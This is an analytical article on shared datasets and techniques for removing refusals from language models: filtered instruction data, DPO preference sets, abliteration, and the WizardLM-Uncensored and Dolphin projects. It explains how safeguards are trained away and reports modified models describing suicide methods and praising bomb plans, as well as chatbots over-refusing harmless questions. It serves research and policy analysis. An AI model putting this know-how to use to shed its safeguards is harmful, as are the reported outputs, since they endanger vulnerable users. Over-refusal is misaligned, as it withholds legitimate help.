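# Publicly shared datasets built to strip refusals from language models

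## What these datasets are and why refusals can be trained away

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines a request. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as how to make explosives. Since 2023, hobbyists, researchers and small companies have openly shared datasets that train models to answer requests other chat models decline. The makers of these models usually call them "uncensored", but "modified models" is a more neutral term. Nearly all of the datasets are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models and datasets.

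Some of the demand comes from over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) reports that users of commercial chatbots complain about it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told NPR he objects more broadly to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable. The report also mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model. The datasets work for all of these people because a chat model learns to refuse from examples, and further examples can change what it has learned.

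### From base model to chat model

Training begins with trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web. The model predicts each next token, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents* that a base model treats an instruction as the opening of a document to complete.

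To turn a pretrained model into an assistant, developers first train it on an instruction dataset, which pairs requests with replies for the model to imitate. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early example from 2022, used roughly 13,000 replies written by people. Modern datasets often contain millions of replies, many written by other language models. Developers then train the model on a preference dataset, which gives two replies to each request and marks one as better. This makes the model more likely to produce replies like the better one. Both stages adjust the parameters that pretraining produced, and the model receives no separate list of forbidden topics.

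Olmo 3, a model whose developers also published its training data, got most of its explicit training in what to decline from a small part of that data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers built the instruction dataset by gathering requests from several sources, replacing replies by older models such as GPT-3.5 with replies by GPT-4.1, and then filtering and mixing the result. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the data, lists about 2.1 million instruction pairs and 150,000 preference pairs. Two safety collections account for some 60,000 of the instruction pairs (about 3 per cent) and 14,000 of the preference pairs (about 9.5 per cent).

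### What the imitation loss rewards

Instruction training uses the same loss function as pretraining, except that the text to predict is now the reply. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal, spells it out token by token. For whole replies it comes to this:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\frac{\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x_1) + \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x_2) + \dots + \log p_\theta(y_N \mid x_N)}{N}$$

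The dataset holds *N* pairs, each a request *x* with its reply *y*, and *p* is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the whole reply. This probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token, given the request and the tokens before it. The loss is the negative log-probability of the reply given the request, averaged over the dataset. A reply with a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6 to the sum being averaged, while one with a probability of one in two adds about 0.7.

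The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the replies in the dataset, whether or not those replies are true, useful or dangerous. It treats refusals and answers alike, as strings of tokens to imitate. Because the probabilities of all possible replies to a request add up to one, raising the probability of one reply lowers the combined probability of the others. Training on refusals therefore makes a model more likely to refuse. If the dataset answers every request, training makes the model more likely to answer instead, even though no example mentions refusal.

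A model can learn to refuse from few examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a finding by Federico Bianchi and colleagues that a mix with about 5 per cent refusals is often enough for safe replies to about 95 per cent of toxic prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary pairs and 256 safety pairs. Afterwards Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with only 2 per cent of plainly harmful requests. However, it answered only about 40 per cent of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and it still complied with about a fifth of disguised harmful requests.

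Kim and Kim also traced refusals to particular training examples. In this experiment, all 256 safety replies explained what was wrong with the request, but only the replies to requests containing one chosen word, about 51 of them, also opened with a stock refusal phrase. When the chosen word was "shoot", the trained model answered 72 per cent of 50 harmless questions containing that word, compared with 88 per cent when no reply in the data had such a phrase. For "kill", it answered 76 per cent, compared with 82 per cent, a difference of three questions. The model answered fewer harmless questions for all five words they tried, but it also answered fewer questions about money whichever word was chosen, so the link between word and refusal is weaker than the "shoot" result alone suggests.

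*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result from training Google's Gemma-2-9B on replies alone, without the requests. Versions trained on data that included refusals still refused far more unsafe requests than versions trained on data without them.

Later training can change how often a model refuses. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, took a finished chat version of Olmo 3 and trained it further on refusals and harmless answers in many languages. The share of harmful requests that it answered unsafely fell from 21.5 to 4.3 per cent, while its refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 2.7 to 28.4 per cent. A round of preference training then lowered the two figures to 2.9 and 19.8 per cent. The over-refusal figures may be too high, because human raters agreed with only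 65 per cent of the "harmless" labels. This training was meant to increase refusals of harmful requests, but someone who wants fewer refusals can run the same procedure on different data.

### Kinds of dataset

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of modified models in cybercrime, divide the datasets by what they contain.

A refusal-filtered dataset (also called "de-aligned") is an ordinary instruction dataset from which someone has deleted the refusals and moralising replies. The remaining examples may be entirely innocuous, such as cooking advice, code and homework help. A well-known early example is a filtered version of the WizardLM instruction data from 2023. Lin and colleagues found eight filtering scripts that had been used to make 12 datasets. The scripts search for 227 stock phrases in all, so they will miss a refusal in unusual words and throw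 out a useful answer that happens to contain a listed phrase.

A harmful-content dataset ("toxic") contains harmful replies for a model to imitate. Training on it teaches the model to produce harmful material, as well as to answer every request. Lin and colleagues traced 55 of these datasets to language models, including 11 explicitly to models without safeguards, and 28 to websites such as Reddit and role-play forums.

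Preference data can also train a model to answer instead of refusing. For each request, such a dataset marks an answer as the better reply and a refusal as the worse one, so training directly makes refusals less likely instead of just leaving them out of the examples. Lin and colleagues have no separate class for preference data and count at least one such dataset as toxic, so their two classes are based on content, not training method.

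Abliteration weakens refusal by directly editing a model's parameters, with no further training or example replies. It needs only lists of harmful and harmless requests, which help locate the internal pattern that accompanies refusal so that the edit can suppress it. According to NPR, Hugging Face now has more abliterated models than models that lost their guardrails in other ways, so datasets are one of several routes to a modified model.

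### Never teaching refusal, and undoing it

Developers make "uncensored" models in two ways. Some train a base model on an instruction dataset without refusals. The resulting model follows instructions and seldom declines, because nobody taught it to decline. Others take a chat model that already refuses and train it further, or edit it, until it stops refusing. Both approaches can use the same refusal-filtered dataset.

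Lin and colleagues' list includes both a model built from the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 with three filtered datasets and Mistral-7B-v0.1 itself, which never had any moderation to remove. Including both is defensible in a list of models a criminal could use, but counting both would overstate how often people strip safeguards.

The distinction also matters for prevention. Much research on open models tries to make safeguards hard to train away, which can only help where safeguards exist. Barolo notes that developers often release the base model alongside the chat version. Anyone who wants a model that does not refuse can then start from the base model, which has no refusal training to undo, though they must still teach it to follow instructions.

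Even base models decline some harmful requests, according to work reviewed in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), presumably because their training text includes refusals by people and, by now, chatbots. So training on a dataset with the refusals filtered out does not guarantee a model that never refuses.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on common, benign datasets can erode safeguards unintentionally. This is unsurprising given the imitation loss, because examples of answered requests train the model to answer. Deliberate attempts need little data. The November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that fewer than 100 examples have been enough to reverse techniques meant to make models resist harmful fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*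 (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that protective methods can at best make this laborious.

### Open weights and copies

All of this requires access to the model's parameters, also called weights. A company such as Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models on its own servers and lets users send requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on a private computer and alter it. This is why *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges the safeguards of open-weight models much easier to remove. It adds that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

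Hugging Face is the largest host for such models and their associated data. Uploaders can attach a description, called a model card or a dataset card. In a dataset card, they may explain where the examples came from, what they removed and what the data are for. Outsiders rely heavily on these cards because nobody can test hundreds of thousands of models one by one, but the cards may be incomplete. Of the 11,598 models listed by Lin and colleagues, only 637 had cards that named their training datasets.

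A developer also cannot withdraw released model weights as it can a commercial service. Casper and colleagues compare two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outsiders found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for everybody. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Hugging Face can take a page down, but downloaded copies keep working, and a corrected version helps only people who choose to install it.

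In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) found that other users had repackaged each original modified model 2.4 times on average, often in compressed formats for home computers and under separate accounts. Uploaders also merge datasets. Lin and colleagues identified 53 refusal-filtered datasets built from earlier ones. If the host deletes one of those sources, its examples remain in the merged dataset.

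### How many there are

In August 2025 Lin and colleagues reported 161 refusal-filtered and 398 harmful-content datasets on Hugging Face. They collected 1,309 datasets mentioned in the cards of some 17,000 models, labelled 171 by hand from their descriptions, and had a neural network infer the rest from the card texts and from which models and datasets derived from which. On the hand-labelled datasets, precision was 92.5 per cent and recall was 90.6 per cent. Links to other models and datasets could mislead the network. It classified a coding dataset advertised as uncensored as ordinary because most of the models and datasets related to it were ordinary. In a check of sampled datasets, those labelled "de-aligned" contained fewer refusals and those labelled "toxic" contained more harmful replies. 10a Labs, using a keyword search and a single pass by GPT-5 as classifier, counted 178 "malicious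 datasets" among uploads from January 2024 to March 2026. The smaller number does not show a decline, because 10a Labs left out 2023, searched differently, and did not measure how often the classifier erred.

### The same data in other hands

Research on making models safer also involves harmful text and deleted refusals. Safety classifiers, programs that flag dangerous requests or replies, need examples of both. WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts and replies from the makers of one such classifier, is also the larger of the two safety collections in Olmo 3's training data. Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,500 of its harmful prompts into a multilingual corpus of more than a million, and published the result, including refusals and harmless counterparts, behind a content warning. Their main obstacle was that chat models often refused even to translate the harmful prompts, so they first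 had to replace the dangerous words with placeholders.

Refusals also hinder research on detoxification, the rewriting of abusive language into civil language. For *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) had open-weight models rewrite toxic comments in German, French, Spanish and Russian, and published 16,000 pairs of toxic and cleaned-up text. Some of the models refused, and the researchers used a classifier to filter out those refusals as routine quality control. The process is similar to making a refusal-filtered dataset, but it produces training data for removing abuse.

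One fix for over-refusal, in which models refuse harmless requests, resembles refusal filtering even more closely. Kim and Kim deleted the stock refusal phrases from their 256 safety examples and kept the explanations of why each request was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 71 per cent of the harmless questions in one test set, up from 39. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 per cent on one test and rose from 2 to 6 per cent on another. The explanations evidently provided most of the protection, and a refusal-filtered dataset omits them too.

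Some security professionals also defend modified models. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they help catch bad actors and support cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said police may use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

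## The filtered WizardLM dataset of 2023

WizardLM was one of many open chat models that appeared in early 2023. Its developers started from LLaMA, a base model that Meta had given to researchers and that soon leaked. They trained it on 70,000 pairs of requests and replies made with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that also powered ChatGPT. Their method, Evol-Instruct, has a language model rewrite simple requests into harder ones and then answer them.

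Having OpenAI's model write the replies was much cheaper than paying people, but whenever the model declined a request or added a moral warning, that reply became an example for WizardLM to imitate. *Whitepaper · Vision*, an undated document from Dolphin, a later series of modified models, says this is why open models refuse, and that most open-source labs still train on text from ChatGPT or Claude.

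Eric Hartford, the software engineer who started the Dolphin series, first tried to remove these inherited refusals from the WizardLM data. In the New York Times article *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech*, Thompson (2023) reports that Hartford began this work after Microsoft laid him off. He was impressed by ChatGPT but frustrated by its refusals. In May 2023 he released WizardLM-Uncensored, trained on a copy of the data without the refusals and moralising replies he had deleted.

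### What the filter deleted

In *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* (May 2023), the programmer Simon Willison computed a short fingerprint of every request in both files and searched for requests that appeared only in the original. He found 15,026, or 21.5 per cent of the original 70,000. Hartford's copy had the remaining 54,974 rows, so Hartford seems to have deleted whole rows without adding new requests.

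Hartford called the shorter file "unfiltered", although he had made it by filtering. He presumably meant that it was free of OpenAI's restrictions. Willison kept this naming in his analysis, where "filtered" refers to the complete original.

Willison looked at random samples of the deleted rows and soon found mistakes. One deleted row had nothing to do with ethics. The user asked for the most frequent digit in a text but did not include the text. The model sensibly apologised, explained that as an AI language model it could not answer without the text, and asked for it.

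Willison then found Hartford's script, which discarded any reply containing a phrase from a long list. The list included apologies and the word "respectful", so the script would delete advice on how to write a respectful letter of complaint.

Willison did not count the mistakes, but his file sizes suggest that there were many. The deleted rows took up 34 of the original 130 megabytes, which makes the average deleted pair about 30 per cent longer than the average pair that Hartford kept. Refusals are usually short, so unless the deleted requests were unusually long, many of the deleted replies must have been full answers that happened to contain a listed phrase. The script deleted 21.5 per cent of the pairs, but OpenAI's model probably refused a much smaller share of the requests.

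These mistakes may also have affected what the new model learned. A model trained on few replies that ask for missing information is less likely to ask for it and may invent an answer instead. Hartford published the script alongside the data, so anyone could run it on another dataset and repeat the same mistakes.

### What deletion can and cannot do

Hartford trained WizardLM-Uncensored from LLaMA rather than from the finished WizardLM, so there was no refusal training to undo. WizardLM had no separate moderation layer, so Thompson's description of a model "retrained to counteract its moderation layer" is misleading.

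Deleting a pair removes one term from the imitation loss. Training no longer rewards the model for that refusal, but no new term penalises refusing. Deletion also adds no examples of answered harmful requests, because the script removed each request along with its reply. If the new model answers a dangerous question, it is generalising from the tens of thousands of ordinary questions answered in the data.

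A model trained on the filtered dataset draws its answers largely from pretraining. "The information is already in the base model," Hartford told 404 Media for its article *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*.

Thompson reports that in tests by The New York Times, WizardLM-Uncensored declined some prompts, including one about building a bomb, but described ways to harm people and gave detailed instructions for using drugs. ChatGPT refused similar prompts. WizardLM-Uncensored's refusals contradict the claim by Lin and colleagues that a model trained on refusal-filtered data "answers all the questions".

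Hartford later gave his own explanation for such refusals in *Model is not uncensored*, a Hugging Face discussion in which a user complained that a Dolphin model had declined a question about making an illegal drug. Hartford replied that "uncensored" meant only that the instruction dataset contained no refusals. He wrote that the base model had its own biases, which he could not undo. He said that to train a model to be uncensored, he would have to give it many examples of unethical answers, "a step I am unwilling to take".

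The user suspected that some refusals had stayed in the data, because the base model, Mistral 7B, did not refuse to continue such text. This is plausible, because a filter that searches for stock phrases could easily miss a refusal like the one the user quoted. That reply contained a warning that making the drug was illegal and dangerous and a suggestion to get help for addiction, but no apology or reminder that the speaker was an AI.

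Hartford may still have been right about the base model. A model that continues a document is not yet acting as an assistant, and it may show a tendency to refuse only after it has learned that role. Someone would have to search the Dolphin training data for unusually worded refusals to decide between the two explanations.

### Hartford's arguments and the replies

Hartford defended his models in a May 2023 blog post and in interviews, and the Dolphin project repeats his arguments almost word for word. He uses "alignment" to mean the values and refusals that developers train into a chat model. He also asked GPT-4 to argue against him and published the result in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, where he conceded that "both sides have validity" but considered his own argument stronger.

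#### No single culture's values should bind everyone

Hartford wrote that ChatGPT generally follows American popular culture and American law, with a liberal and progressive bias. He argued that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each "deserve their model".

He has some outside support. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023) found that major chatbots' policies on disinformation, misinformation and hate speech did not meet the standards of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. However, the treaty does not apply directly to private companies, as the organisation acknowledges, and a policy can be too strict without favouring one culture. Abeba Birhane, who studies bias in training data, made the related complaint to 404 Media that outsiders can inspect open datasets, even bad ones, but know little about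 OpenAI's.

Deleting refusals does little to solve the problem, though. OpenAI's model also wrote the 54,974 replies that Hartford kept, so any political or cultural slant in those answers remained. The resulting models did not represent a community's considered views either. When 404 Media asked about race and intelligence, ChatGPT refused to answer. The answer from WizardLM-7B-Uncensored was that there was "some evidence" for racial differences, while the answer from a Dolphin model was that such claims were unscientific. Both models came from Hartford, and probably neither he nor anyone else had chosen these positions for them.

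The argument is also stronger for disputed political questions than for requests to help with violence, because people of very different cultures would want a model to refuse those requests. The Dolphin project itself accepts that a popular public chatbot should resist giving dangerous answers, such as instructions for building a bomb.

#### Refusals block legitimate fiction and research

The Dolphin project argues that a novelist may need a villain who does terrible things, citing *Game of Thrones*. It also defends erotic role-play and curiosity, saying that wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one.

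There is good evidence that chatbots refuse too much. In a test by the technology site Gizmodo, carried by Quartz, Google's Gemini answered the question "Where is Gaza" by recommending a web search, while the other chatbots gave detailed geographic answers. Volunteers built Open Assistant, an independent chatbot from 2023, and their team lead, Andreas Köpf, told Thompson that early versions of its safety system also blocked responses to legitimate questions.

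Some research needs a model that will write harmful text. *RewardBench* (2024) is a test of reward models, which score the replies of other models during training. One part checks whether a reward model scores a refusal above a harmful answer, so the researchers needed harmful answers. They first tried the Zephyr model, which gave inconsistent results, and then switched to a Dolphin model, which was "far more stable".

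Researchers like these have a strong case for access to a modified model. The novelist's case is weaker, because a chatbot with fewer mistaken refusals would also solve the problem. Kim and Kim's experiment in 2026 showed that developers can reduce over-refusal while keeping most of the protection against harmful requests. Hobbyists had few such alternatives in 2023, but that no longer justifies removing every refusal. Curiosity is the hardest case to assess, because a model cannot distinguish a curious person from someone who intends to build the bomb.

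#### Owners should control their software

Hartford wrote, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compared a language model to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife, which all do what their owners want, and said that users are responsible for what they do with the output. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, whose tool Heretic automates abliteration, made a similar comparison in comments to NPR in 2026. He also argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

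The comparison to a knife is weakest when a model does more than follow an instruction, because a knife cannot encourage its user. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, told NPR that this encouragement worries him most. He said some abliterated models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful praise, which could push an isolated person further towards violence.

Owning a model also does not protect the owner when the owner is the person at risk. When a reporter for 404 Media asked a Dolphin model about suicide, it first gave a warning and a hotline number, then described methods when the reporter insisted.

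Yannic Kilcher, a co-founder of Open Assistant, defended open chatbots on different grounds. He told Thompson that fake news does harm when people distribute it, and that nobody would care about 10,000 false articles on his hard drive. This is a reasonable argument for leaving platforms to deal with the disinformation they spread, but it does not apply to instructions for violence or self-harm, which can do damage without anyone publishing them.

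Hartford also told Thompson that nobody could stop such models, any more than they could have stopped the printing press or the car. He may be right, but releasing one could still cause harm. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, accepted in the same article that the models would not censor themselves and asked what solution would suit a society that values free speech.

#### Other values can be added later

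Hartford told 404 Media that he does not oppose alignment but wants service providers to choose it. A Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could then start from the same model and each add its own rules. Willison quotes a description of WizardLM-13B-Uncensored that already gives this as the purpose of the filtering.

This is technically possible, since further training can make a model refuse more often, and it makes sense for a business that is answerable for what its chatbot tells customers. But someone who downloads the model and runs it at home has no service provider to add rules and, according to the argument from ownership, should not have to accept any. Hartford's two arguments therefore lead to different results, because he promises that somebody will add safeguards while also defending the right to do without them.

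People can also add values that Hartford might not welcome. In the First Amendment Coalition's digest of Thompson's article, the psychologist Gary Marcus warns that an uncensored chatbot is easy to retrain for campaigns of lies, with potentially billions of variations that sound like real people.

The Dolphin project goes further than Hartford did in these interviews and claims that customised alignment must start from an instruction-trained model without any alignment. This is too strong, because Neuwinger and colleagues changed a finished chat model's refusal rate without first removing its safeguards, and Dolphin itself has built on a model that already had instruction training.

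### The Dolphin series

Dolphin began in 2023 as an open version of Orca, a Microsoft model. A grant from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing, but Hartford told 404 Media that the firm had no control over the project. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* attributes 499 of 1,643 uncensored applications on GitHub, or 30 per cent, to the Dolphin family, whose share is large mainly because Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offers Dolphin by default. The paper also counts a quarter of all 1,643, not just those using Dolphin, as explicitly malicious, again relying on an unchecked classifier. The commercial AI service Venice.ai commissioned a Dolphin version of a Mistral model, made by further training and direct editing of the parameters, and reported a refusal rate of 2.2 per cent. Hartford's group, Quixi AI, formerly Cognitive Computations, now refers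 visitors to a separate account for Dolphin. The Dolphin project reports more than 5 million downloads a month and offers a general model, one for role-play and one whose restrictions users can adjust with each request. It still deletes refusals from its training data, but it now also has to undo refusals already trained into the models it starts from. It says that even base models have been trained to refuse some requests since Llama 2, and its largest listed model starts from Tulu 3, a finished chat model. The project is also building a network that pays people in digital tokens for the use of their idle graphics cards, partly so that it can run models that ordinary hosting companies might not accept.

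## Preference data that reward answering over refusing

Preference data can go further than Hartford's filter, because training a model to prefer an answer over a refusal directly penalises refusing. Developers also use preference data to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers use it to stop models refusing harmless ones. Since late 2023, people have also shared preference datasets that favour harmful answers.

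### Direct preference optimisation

To teach a language model from preferences, developers used to train a separate reward model to score replies, then use reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This method, known as DPO, is simpler and needs less compute, and people can apply it to preference data published by others.

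The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a common assumption about preferences. Under this model, the probability that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two replies' rewards. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns that difference into a probability.

Reinforcement learning looks for the model with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. A number β sets the size of the penalty. The best model under this objective takes each reply's original probability, multiplies it by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this relation for the reward. The reward of a reply is then β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its original probability, plus a term that depends only on the request. That term is the same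 for both replies in a pair, so it disappears from the difference, and no separate reward model is necessary. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta_{\text{chosen}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}}\right]\right), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}$$

"Chosen" and "rejected" are the usual names for the better and worse replies. At the start of training the model is identical to the original, so both Δ values are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger for pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

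#### A harmless example

Suppose a chat model wrongly refuses to explain how to "kill" a computer process, which only means closing a program. The preference pair consists of the instructions and the refusal. Partway through training, Δ is +2 for the instructions, which are now about 7.4 times as likely as they were in the original model. Δ is −1 for the refusal, which is about 0.37 times as likely as before. With β = 0.1, the loss depends on which reply the dataset marks as better:

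$$\text{answer better:} \quad -\log \sigma(0.1 \times [2 - (-1)]) = -\log \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.55$$

$$\text{refusal better:} \quad -\log \sigma(0.1 \times [-1 - 2]) = -\log \sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.85$$

The two calculations use the same model and the same two replies, and differ only in which reply is labelled as preferred. In the first, the loss has already fallen below 0.69, and further training keeps moving the model away from refusing. In the second, the loss has risen above 0.69, and training pushes the model back towards refusing. The formula has no term for whether the request was about killing a computer process or a person.

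A model with a low loss may still refuse, because Δ measures change from the original model. If the original was 60 times as likely to write the refusal as the answer, the refusal is still about three times as likely after the changes in the example. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two Δ values, so values of −1 for the answer and −4 for the refusal would give the same loss of 0.55, even though the model would have become less likely to write either reply.

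### Preference sets that favour harmful answers

By the end of 2023, within months of the DPO paper, Hugging Face hosted at least two preference datasets that appear in the study by Lin and colleagues. They describe one only as known to contain harmful content. The other is for sexual role-play, which many chat models refuse.

These purposes deserve different judgements. Sexual fiction for adults is legal in many countries, and a model that writes it does not necessarily help anyone commit a crime. But a stated purpose does not limit what people do with the data or the resulting models. Lin and colleagues found 37 web applications that used modified models for sexual role-play, and 78 per cent of them offered character prompts that users could adapt for role-play of child sexual abuse. The study does not connect those applications to this dataset.

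Lin and colleagues also tested a model whose card listed the general harmful set among its training data. They gave it 55 harmful prompts, five from each of 11 categories, and counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of the 227 stock phrases from the filtering scripts. By that measure, the model answered 51 of the 55 prompts (92.73 per cent). Modified models averaged 69 per cent in the same test.

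Refusals that the phrase list missed probably did not inflate this result much. Two language models also rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5, averaging 4.84 and 4.87. If those averages cover all 55 replies, neither rater can have given the lowest score to more than two replies. The phrase count might be slightly too low if some answers contained a listed phrase.

This result, however, is weak evidence of how much the preference set contributed. Lin and colleagues describe the starting model as uncensored, so it presumably refused little before training on this dataset. The new data added almost nothing if that model already answered 50 of the 55 prompts, but a great deal if it answered only 20. The footnote that reports the 92.73 per cent does not give the starting model's score.

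A before-and-after comparison would still leave some doubt about the dataset's effect, because further training on ordinary data can also weaken safeguards. A better experiment would train a second copy of the starting model on the same number of harmless preference pairs and compare all three models on the same prompts. It would also need more prompts, because with only 55, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 83 to 97 per cent.

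### Preference data against over-refusal

Ordinary safety data contribute to over-refusal, the problem that over-refusal data are meant to solve. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that training three base models on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, a public collection of about 160,000 preference pairs, made them safer but also made them refuse more safe requests. Many of the preferred replies in the "harmless" part of the dataset were poor, either expressing uncertainty about what to say or answering with a question.

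To correct overrefusal, researchers collect harmless requests that look dangerous and train the model to answer them. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, had a language model write toxic requests in seven languages and then rewrite them as harmless ones that still sounded risky. A moderation step removed any that remained toxic. A Llama 2 model and a DeepSeek model both refused one of the remaining requests, for a humorous picture of a well-known politician "while respecting their rights".

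Pan and colleagues noticed that many requests in an older collection of 80,000 seldom caused refusals and that models represented them much like ordinary harmless requests, so training on them would correct little. They then selected requests whose internal representations were close to the model's boundary between answering and refusing. Preference training on these requests reduced refusals of harmless prompts.

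This kind of training can also affect how the model responds to requests it should refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces over-refusal to pretraining, where base models learn to represent seemingly toxic and truly toxic requests as similar, so what a model learns about one kind carries over to the other. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens during training, using measurements on a Llama 2 chat model. The parameter changes that taught the model to refuse harmful requests were closer to those that would make it refuse harmless lookalikes than to those that would make it answer them. A training step on a harmful request can therefore make the model more likely to refuse a harmless one, even if every label in the data is correct.

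Presumably the effect also works in reverse, and a dataset made up only of answered lookalikes would make a model refuse some harmful requests less often. *OPIUM* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, though its method adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs and uses no preference data. A standard adjustment towards refusal cut a Qwen model's compliance with harmful prompts from 32.5 to 14.1 per cent, but it also cut full answers to harmless prompts from 56.3 to 38.4 per cent. The improved method raised full answers to harmless prompts to 61.3 per cent, but compliance with harmful prompts rose to 27.5 per cent, reversing nearly three-quarters of the standard adjustment's safety gain.

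Other methods seem to avoid most of this drawback. Chen and colleagues trained on harmful requests, plainly harmless ones, and lookalikes, which are harmless but resemble harmful requests. They altered only the updates from the lookalikes, removing the part that lay along the main directions of refusal training, and added a second objective that pushes the model's representations of harmful and lookalike requests apart. They left the updates from harmful requests unchanged, because weakening them could make the model refuse fewer of those requests. Their method beat the next-best one by up to 14 per cent on over-refusal and 1.2 per cent on safety, both in relative terms. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that harmless examples chosen to resemble the content that sets off refusals also work better than generic ones, although its tests relied on keywords to detect refusals.

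The most capable commercial models may no longer need much preference data that rewards answering over refusing. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that the classic over-refusal tests were close to saturated for six production models in August 2026.

### Telling the two apart from a dataset card

Kim and Kim illustrate over-refusal with two questions, how to blow up a balloon and how to blow up a house. Preference data that rate an answer above a refusal correct a mistake if the question is about the balloon, but remove a safeguard if it is about the house. A dataset card could accurately describe either kind of data as making a model more helpful and less likely to refuse.

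Lin and colleagues found that the wording of descriptions does little to identify these datasets. When they searched descriptions for words such as "uncensored", only 45 per cent of the datasets they flagged were correct matches, and they missed about 41 per cent of those they should have found. A language model that read each description reached 71 per cent precision but still missed about a third. The correct labels also came from people reading descriptions. Their close agreement shows that they understood the descriptions in the same way, but not that the descriptions were accurate.

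A count of refusals in a dataset is uninformative without knowing whether they are chosen or rejected replies. Lin and colleagues sampled 500 replies from each of ten datasets and found an average of 96.5 refusals in the two harmful ones, compared with 58 in the seven ordinary ones. Preference data could explain why datasets meant to stop a model refusing contain more refusals, because such data needs refusals as its rejected replies. The study does not say whether the two harmful datasets were preference sets.

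A few more labels would settle most cases. *DOG-DPO* (2026) describes several public safety sets in which the chosen reply is a refusal or the safer of two replies. One of them, PKU-SafeRLHF, also has a label for each reply that states whether it is safe. *Suan* (2026) used those labels to build preference pairs, with two extra fields recording whether the chosen and the rejected reply were safe. With such fields, the three kinds of data look different:

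| Purpose of the data | Request | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests | Harmful | Safe: a refusal or safe alternative | Unsafe: a harmful answer |
| Reducing over-refusal | Harmless | Safe: an answer | Safe: a refusal |
| Rewarding harmful answers | Harmful | Unsafe: a harmful answer | Safe: a refusal |

A dataset card could then report the share of pairs in which an unsafe reply beats a safe one. In a set made to reduce over-refusal, that share should be close to zero. Few uploaders provide this much detail, even for uncontroversial data. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, examined five popular preference sets and found that most lacked rich labels for individual examples. In four of the five, an independent reward model agreed with the choice of better reply in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs.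 Some of the disagreements may be the reward model's mistakes, but even with a card, users can't be sure that every pair favours the intended kind of reply. Djuhera and colleagues had a language model label every example for safety, among other things, so a host or researcher could add such labels after publication.

The labels would still depend on somebody's definition of "safe". Of the 55 prompts in Lin and colleagues' test, 15 concerned adult content, political campaigning or tailored financial advice. Companies restrict these in their usage policies, but an uploader could reasonably consider many such requests harmless. Comparing only answers with refusals also leaves out better replies. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites a proposal for "safe completions", which meet the user's underlying need without the harmful details. It also lists reasons to decline that are unrelated to safety,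 such as an incomplete request. Always marking the answer as better would discourage those replies too.

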